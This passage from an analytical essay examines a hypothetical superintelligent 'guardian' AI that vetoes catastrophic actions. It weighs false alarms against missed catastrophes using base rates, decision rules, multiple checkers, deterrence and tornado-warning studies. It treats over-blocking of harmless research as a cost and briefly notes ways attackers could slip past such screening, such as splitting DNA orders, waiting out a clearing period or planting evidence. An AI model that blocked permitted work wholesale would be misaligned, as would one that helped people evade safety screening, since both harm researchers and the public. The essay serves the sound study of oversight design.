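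That argument accepts that harms and benefits should be weighed, but disputes the numbers. A more basic objection is that some things are wrong even if they do more good than harm. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, argues that it matters more to avoid mistakenly restricting people's liberty than to avoid mistakenly leaving them free. On the strongest version of this view, the state wrongs each innocent person it detains, and a benefit to others can't make up for that wrong. A larger L would then not justify detaining people on weaker evidence.

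The objection is weaker against a veto than against prison. A person whose experiment the guardian stops can still do almost anything else. The veto is more like quarantine, which also restricts people who have done nothing wrong but which philosophers criticize much less than preventive detention. But someone who could accept detaining a hundred innocent people for every plotter might still reject a billion false vetoes for every catastrophe prevented.

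A defender of the guardian could reply that it improves everyone's prospects, judged before anyone knows who will receive a false veto. In the break-even example, a person who lives for 80 years has about a 1% chance of receiving a false veto, while the guardian lowers their lifetime chance of dying in a catastrophe by about 1.2 percentage points. Nearly everyone would accept this trade unless a false veto were about as bad as death.

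But the reply assumes that false vetoes would fall evenly on everyone, and the filters on current AI models suggest that they wouldn't. If all the false vetoes fell on a million biologists, each would receive one a year. The biologists would bear nearly all of the burden for a benefit that everybody shares, and they could reasonably object even if the benefits outweighed the harms overall.

### Limiting false alarms first

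The expected-loss rule needs values for B and L, and Feng and colleagues point out that assigning such values is sometimes "difficult or immoral". The Neyman-Pearson method, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed around 1930, doesn't need them. It sets a maximum for one error rate and then makes the other as low as possible. A guardian using this method would cap the false alarm rate and then stop as many catastrophes as the cap allows.

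The best way to do this also uses the likelihood ratio. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) sets out, gives conditions under which the best rule is to act whenever the ratio exceeds a cutoff determined by the cap. A guardian that minimises expected loss would therefore rank actions in the same order, and the two methods differ only in where they put the cutoff. Kaplow (2024) argues that likelihood-ratio tests can also clarify legal standards such as the burden of proof, although legal scholars have given them only modest attention.

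The table applies several caps to the guardian with a d′ of 5.4 that screens a billion actions a year.

| Cap on the false alarm rate | False vetoes per year | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 75% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 28% |

A cap protects harmless people no matter how bad the feared catastrophe is, so a guardian couldn't use a more frightening estimate of L to justify more vetoes. But *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) points out that the other error, here missed catastrophes, can become very large. In the last row of the table, the guardian misses nearly three quarters of catastrophes. The paper's method lets a system leave some cases undecided to reduce its errors, but an action that the guardian can't decide about still has to go ahead or wait.

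Somebody also has to choose the cap. In statistical tests it is usually 5%, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes as a longstanding convention. A 5% cap would permit this guardian 50 million false vetoes a year. Every cap also implies a judgment about how bad a catastrophe is compared with a false veto. For this guardian, a cap of 1 in 1,000 minimises expected loss only if a catastrophe is about 126 billion times as bad. People who chose that cap to avoid making the comparison would still be acting as if they had accepted that ratio.

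The mathematics doesn't determine which error to cap first. When diagnosing a severe disease, missing a sick patient is the more serious error, so Feng and colleagues would cap it first. A guardian that first limited its misses to one in a million would have to veto about 25% of harmless actions, or 250 million a year.

### Can anyone know B and L well enough?

Multiplying the number of false vetoes by B assumes that each additional veto does the same harm. Suppose ten laboratories are independently developing the same vaccine. Stopping one would do little harm, because the other nine would probably succeed, but stopping all ten would leave the world without the vaccine. A guardian with a mistaken belief about the virus would tend to stop all ten. Researchers might also abandon a whole field because they expected vetoes, and that loss wouldn't appear in a count of stopped projects.

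L is uncertain even for harms that happen every day. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies base their limits for misuse on expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage done by each success. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They found too little evidence to support any numerical limit for biological attacks, and a guardian would need figures for catastrophes that have never happened.

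Uncertainty about L causes the most trouble when L has no upper limit. If L includes everyone who might ever live, it could be 10²⁴ times B. The threshold would then be 10⁻²⁴, and the guardian could hardly be confident that the risk from someone making breakfast was lower than that, so it could justify blocking any action.

This conclusion doesn't account for the chance that a false veto makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by stopping work on a vaccine. If a veto adds q to the probability of catastrophe, its expected loss is about B + qL, and the guardian should veto only when pL is greater than that. As L grows, B becomes negligible and the rule becomes p > q. An unlimited L therefore favours a veto only when p is greater than q, and the guardian may be unable to estimate either of these tiny probabilities.

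A cap on the false alarm rate is most useful in this situation. The chosen limit may be wrong, but people can debate a limit of 1,000 false vetoes a year more sensibly than they can debate whether a risk is 10⁻²⁴ or 10⁻²³.

### Is it a mistake to stop a risky action that would have turned out well?

In the earlier example of a hundred laboratories, each experiment has a 1% chance of starting a civilisation-ending pandemic. Vetoing them all produces about ninety-nine false alarms, but it is hard to say that the guardian has treated any laboratory unfairly, because each was about to expose everyone else to a terrible risk. Similarly, reckless driving is an offence even if the driver hits nobody.

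In another case, a hundred customers order the same DNA sequence. One of them is planning an attack, and the guardian can't tell which. Given what the guardian knows, each order has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe. Vetoing every order would again produce ninety-nine false alarms, but this time those ninety-nine customers weren't doing anything risky. The 1% comes from the guardian's ignorance of their intentions, which the customers themselves know.

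The expected-loss rule gives the same answer in both cases, and precision is also the same. Blackstone's concern for the innocent applies to the customers but hardly at all to the laboratories. The remedies also differ. With more information about the customers, the guardian could approve ninety-nine of the orders. If the laboratories' 1% comes from real unpredictability, more information would not help, and the only ways to avoid the false alarms are to make the experiments safer or let people take the risk.

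Even when the risk is in the action itself, people disagree about how small it must be before nobody has a right to complain. An experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 1.2 billion people has an expected death toll of 1.2, slightly more than if it were certain to kill one person. People who judge by expected deaths will think the guardian should stop the experiment unless its benefits are large. Others consider only the probability, and will think that one in a billion is no risk at all and that the scientists have as much right to proceed as anyone who drives to work.

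## What raises or lowers the share of false alarms?

With a base rate of one in a million, a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a guardian makes about 1,010 false vetoes for each catastrophe it stops. Its designers can change that figure a great deal without making the guardian more intelligent, by choosing what it screens, how often it checks and how long it waits. The people it watches will behave differently once they know about it, which can also change the figure.

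### Screening fewer actions

Suppose the guardian screens only one class of actions, such as experiments on dangerous viruses, in which one action in 1,000 would be catastrophic. With the same error rates, about half its vetoes would be correct.

Screening only one class of actions misses every catastrophe outside that class. Suppose that 1,000 of a billion actions are catastrophic, and that half of those 1,000 belong to a class of 500,000 actions.

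| | Guardian screens everything | Guardian screens only the class |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes stopped | 990 | 495 |
| Catastrophes missed | 10 | 505 |
| False vetoes | about 1 million | about 500 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 49.8% |

Screening everything else too would stop another 495 catastrophes, with about 2,000 false vetoes for each one stopped. By the expected-loss rule, this is worth doing if a catastrophe is more than about 2,000 times as bad as a false veto, and most people would surely put the ratio far higher. So the narrow guardian is probably worse than one that screens everything, despite its excellent precision.

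A better policy is to demand stronger evidence outside the class. Only about one action in 2 million is catastrophic there, so the evidence has to be about 2,000 times as strong to give the same probability of catastrophe. A guardian that uses the base rate of each class does this automatically. Narrow screening is a cruder method, though it leaves most people's lives unwatched.

The table also makes narrow screening look better than it is by keeping the false alarm rate at 0.1%. That rate was an average over all actions, most of which look nothing like a catastrophe, but harmless virus experiments look a lot like dangerous ones. Anthropic's chemical weapons filter, for example, blocked harmless chemistry questions far more often than it blocked ordinary conversations. If the guardian wrongly vetoed 10% of the harmless actions in the class, its precision would be about 1% instead of 50%.

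Attackers may also avoid the screened class once they know its boundaries. If a guardian screened only DNA orders above a certain length, someone could order shorter pieces and join them.

Screening for more warning signs can also produce more false alarms. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a system with 1,000 warning signs, each of which fits 0.5% of innocent people by chance. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has about a 3 in 10³⁵ chance of matching 15 particular signs, but about a 1 in 4,400 chance of matching any 15 of the 1,000. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would therefore flag about 226. Doubling the list while keeping the threshold at 15 would raise that number to about 83,000.

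A system that only counts matching signs needs a stricter threshold whenever it gets more data, because more signs will match by chance. A superintelligence should avoid this problem by weighing each sign by its likelihood ratio, since extra evidence does no harm on average to a system that weighs it correctly.

### A second check

The guardian could send every action it would otherwise veto to a second checker, and stop the action only if that checker agrees. The second check can be slow and use a lot of resources, because it covers only about 1,000 actions in every million. If the two checkers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, they both wrongly flag only one harmless action in a million. The hit rate falls slightly, to 98%, and precision rises to about 50%.

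The physician Jacques Balayla (2020), in *On the Formalism of The Screening Paradox*, gives a formula for how many positive results in a row a medical test needs to reach a chosen precision. If ρ is that precision, the number is

n = ln[ρ(1 − π) / (π(1 − ρ))] / ln(s / f)

rounded up to a whole number. For a precision of 99% at a base rate of one in a million, n is 2.7, so the guardian needs three checks. Together they would catch 97% of catastrophes.

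The formula assumes that the errors are independent, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If a tenth of the first checker's false alarms recur in the second check, precision is only about 1%.

| Share of the first checker's false alarms that recur | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 49.5% |
| 1% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Adding more checkers doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. If every additional checker wrongly flags the same tenth of the first one's false alarms, precision stays near 1% no matter how many are added. The shared mistakes limit how low the false alarm rate can go, as a single guardian's error floor does.

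Copies of one AI make poor second checkers because they learned the same errors from the same training. If that training leads one copy to wrongly classify a harmless virus as airborne, a hundred copies will make the same mistake. A second copy can still catch a random slip, such as an arithmetic error. AIs from different companies are probably better checkers, but they were trained on much of the same text and may share biases about which experiments look sinister.

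Correlation can greatly reduce the amount of evidence that measurements provide. Pollanen estimates that k measurements taken over time are worth only about k/(2τ) independent ones, where τ is how long the correlation lasts. If it lasts for ten measurements, a thousand measurements are worth about fifty independent ones. Related AIs lose independence in a similar way, though the formula isn't about rival AIs.

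The best second check uses different evidence from the first, as American officers did when they compared satellites with radar. People can also measure how many mistakes two checkers share, which is far easier than measuring precision. They could collect 1,000 past experiments that ended harmlessly but that the first checker flags, and show them to the second. If the second checker's mistakes were independent of the first's, it would flag about one of them. If it flagged 100, the third row of the table would apply. This test needs no catastrophes, but it works only if neither checker already knows how the experiments ended.

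### Waiting for more evidence

The guardian could also use sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. It would update the odds after each new piece of evidence and then veto the action, clear it, or keep watching, so the amount of evidence wouldn't be fixed in advance.

Suppose the guardian gets one independent clue a day, each with a d′ of 1. If the action is catastrophic, each clue raises the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.5 on average. Raising the probability from one in a million to 99% takes an increase of 18.4 in the log-odds, or about 37 days. If the guardian also clears an action once the evidence is 100 times more probable for a harmless action than for a catastrophic one, it clears a typical harmless action after about nine days and misses about 1% of catastrophes. A test of fixed length would need about 63 days per action to match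 this accuracy.

Security researchers have proposed addressing the base-rate problem in computer networks by waiting before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best length of time to wait. Waiting can help because a hacker tends to keep setting off alarms, while an ordinary user's false alarm is more often isolated.

The optimal policy is hard to use in many real systems, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, this rule did better than policies companies often use, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of alarms.

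Waiting is useful only if the guardian can still prevent the catastrophe afterwards. Suppose that after a first alarm, the action has a 0.1% chance of being catastrophic, and that a catastrophic action has a 1% chance of causing the disaster during a one-day wait. Waiting then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. If a catastrophe is more than 100,000 times as bad as a false veto, waiting is worse than vetoing immediately, even if the extra day were certain to prevent a false veto.

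When somebody is about to open a vial of virus, waiting even a minute is almost certainly too long. Waiting is then worse than a veto if a catastrophe is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false veto. But if the same person needs a year to grow the virus, the guardian can watch for months at little risk. In cases between these two, it could pause the action temporarily. Pausing a harmless action would still be a false alarm, but it would do less harm than a permanent veto.

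Attackers could also exploit a fixed rule for clearing people. Someone who knew that the guardian usually stopped watching after nine innocent days could behave innocently for that long and then attack.

### Several guardians, each with its own veto

Several countries or companies might each build a guardian, and any one guardian might be able to stop an action. False alarms then accumulate, because a harmless action has to get past every guardian. The table compares this with arrangements in which guardians must agree to stop an action, assuming that their errors are independent.

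| Arrangement | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two, either can veto | 99.99% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Five, any can veto | almost 100% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Two, both must agree | 98% | 0.0001% | 49.5% |
| Three, majority decides | 99.97% | 0.0003% | 25% |

A second guardian with its own veto catches most of the catastrophes that the first one misses, but the first misses so few that the second makes about 100,000 false vetoes for each extra catastrophe it stops. A third guardian makes about 10 million false vetoes for each further catastrophe it stops.

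Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this kind of problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their main model, several agents each estimate the value of an initiative that any of them can carry out alone. All want what is best for everyone, and their errors are random, but the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group. Suppose the initiative's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of four agents would do so about 50% of the time.

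Vetoes have the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic agent decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Another example is a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. In their model, one well-meaning guardian would block 16% of the actions whose true value is +1, and four would block about half.

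Guardians could avoid the curse by taking each other into account, even without communicating. A guardian's veto makes a difference only when all the others would have let the action pass, which is evidence that the action is harmless. Each guardian should therefore require stronger evidence before vetoing as the number of guardians grows. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best thresholds for initiatives whose true values vary as much as the errors in the agents' estimates. Each of two agents should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. For vetoes, the estimate would have to be below −0.54 with two guardians and below −1 with four.

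The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents that allow for their own fallibility largely escape the unilateralist's curse, contrary to the common belief that it affects all groups of agents. A superintelligence could presumably do the same, but it would need to know how many other guardians existed and how independent their errors were.

A majority vote is simpler and, as the table shows, can reduce both kinds of error at once. Bostrom and colleagues explain why with Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to groups whose members are right more often than not and make independent errors. As such a group grows, its average judgment gets more accurate and its most extreme judgment gets less accurate.

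Copies of one AI would mostly veto the same harmless actions, so extra copies would add few false alarms. But they would also catch few additional catastrophes.

### When the guardian deters attackers

So far the base rate has stayed fixed, but a guardian would probably lower it by discouraging some people from trying to cause a catastrophe. Suppose all catastrophic actions are attacks, and the guardian deters nine in ten would-be attackers. Then one in every 10 million actions is catastrophic, instead of ten.

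| Per 10 million actions | Guardian deters nobody | Guardian deters nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes attempted | 10 | 1 |
| Catastrophes that happen | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| False vetoes | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| False vetoes per true veto | about 1,010 | about 10,100 |

A guardian that deters attackers raises its own share of false alarms. If it deters nine in ten attackers, attacks become ten times rarer and its precision falls to about a tenth of what it was. If it deterred every attacker, all its vetoes would be false alarms.

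Balayla describes a similar "screening paradox" in medicine. Doctors screen people for a disease and treat those who have it, so the disease becomes rarer and a positive result becomes less reliable. In one of his examples, a test has a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If treatment cut the share of people with the disease from 20% to 2%, the test's precision would fall from 68% to 15%.

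Balayla's earlier *Prevalence Threshold and the Geometry of Screening Curves* (2020) adds that as a disease becomes rarer, precision falls slowly until prevalence reaches a certain level, and steeply below it. That level is about 26% for the test in the example and about 3% for the guardian. A base rate of one in a million is far below 3%, in the range where precision falls almost in proportion to the base rate.

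Balayla expects low precision to lead to less screening. The public might likewise see thousands of complaints and hardly any attackers, conclude that the guardian was useless, and switch it off, after which the attackers would return. Rarer catastrophes are still a good reason to raise the threshold, because the expected-loss rule requires evidence ten times as strong when catastrophes are ten times rarer. But if the guardian then missed many more attacks, it might lose the deterrent effect that had made them rare.

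Precision can also rise because the guardian deters harmless research. Suppose half of the scientists whose harmless work resembles something dangerous give it up to avoid a veto. If all the false vetoes had been in such work, their number would fall by half and the guardian's precision would roughly double. But the world would lose far more research than the vetoes had blocked.

Precision alone is therefore a poor measure of a guardian's worth. A better measure would compare a world with the guardian to one without it, counting the catastrophes, vetoes and abandoned work in each. Nobody can observe both worlds, so the comparison would have to rely on estimates.

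### Planted evidence

A guardian that can stop any project also gives people a new way to harm their rivals. A drug company could plant messages suggesting that a competitor's vaccine trial was a cover for a weapons programme. Hoax callers already do something similar when they send armed police to a victim's home.

Planted evidence would make little difference in the million-action example, because the guardian already raises so many false alarms without it. It would matter more for a more accurate guardian. Suppose a guardian's false alarm rate is one in a million, so that about half its vetoes are correct. If people plant evidence against one harmless action in 100,000 and it fools the guardian half the time, only about 14% of the guardian's vetoes are correct.

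A guardian that watched everybody might catch people planting evidence, and punishing them would discourage others. But if the guardian too readily believed that evidence was planted, a real attacker could plant crude forgeries against himself to discredit the real evidence. Attackers could also stage many false threats in the hope that the public would demand a higher threshold.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

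A common argument against frequent alarms is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people may ignore a real warning if most warnings are false. The best field evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false. Weather researchers call this share the false alarm ratio, and it equals one minus precision.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter analysed more than 20,000 tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas with different false alarm ratios and controlled for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much warning people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The researchers did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings, so some other difference between the areas could explain the result.

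*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings. The residents were asked within a month of each event what they had done. In counties where the false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

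The residents seemed to have little idea how many warnings were false. More than half were false in most areas, but 65% of residents rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict these ratings after adjusting for other factors. It is therefore unclear how the ratio could have affected the residents' behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

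Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found in four surveys of about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States that the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting. But about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average ratio was about 87%. With ratios that high almost everywhere, the surveys may have had little chance of detecting an effect.

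Studies of floods in Japan are also mixed. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, examined 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods. Places with higher false alarm ratios had more deaths and injuries. However, the researchers had only four ratios, one for each prefecture, so any other difference between the prefectures could explain the result.

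Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of the Kyushu region. The actual false alarm ratio was not significantly related to how many false alarms people thought there were. But people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found. This effect was weaker among people who had felt pleased or at ease after a false alarm.

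In the largest study, *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) tracked the movements of 17 million phones around more than 3,000 air raid alerts in Ukraine between March and September 2022. At first, people moved quickly after an alert, but their response faded over the following months. It faded just as much where fewer of the recent alerts had been false, so false alarms do not seem to be the reason. It faded most where people had spent the most time under alert, which suggests fatigue. Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that 8% to 15% of the civilian casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

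These studies don't settle how strong the cry-wolf effect is. The Ukrainian results suggest that many alarms can wear people out even when the alarms are fairly accurate. A guardian with good precision could also wear people out if it intervened often.

### When people cannot ignore the alarm

The guardian's veto would stop an action whether or not anyone believed the alarm, unlike a tornado warning, which works only if people respond to it. The veto would be just as effective after a thousand uses, so the cry-wolf effect could not directly lower the guardian's hit rate.

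But a mistaken veto does more harm than a mistaken warning, because a scientist has to stop even if she knows the experiment is safe, whereas people can ignore a warning they know is wrong. People also soon find out whether a tornado has come. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, they felt much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning. A scientist whose experiment the guardian vetoes never sees the danger pass, and may feel only resentment.

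Since people can't ignore a veto, those who distrust the guardian would have to evade it or try to get rid of it. They might move their work to places it can't monitor, stop keeping records, or vote for politicians who promise to switch it off. Evasion would lower the hit rate by hiding some real attacks from the guardian.

Evasion by harmless people would also make secrecy, one of the guardian's best clues, less useful for identifying attackers. Suppose half of all attackers hide their work, but only 1% of harmless researchers do. Secrecy then has a likelihood ratio of 50. If false vetoes led a quarter of harmless researchers to hide their work, the ratio would fall to 2.
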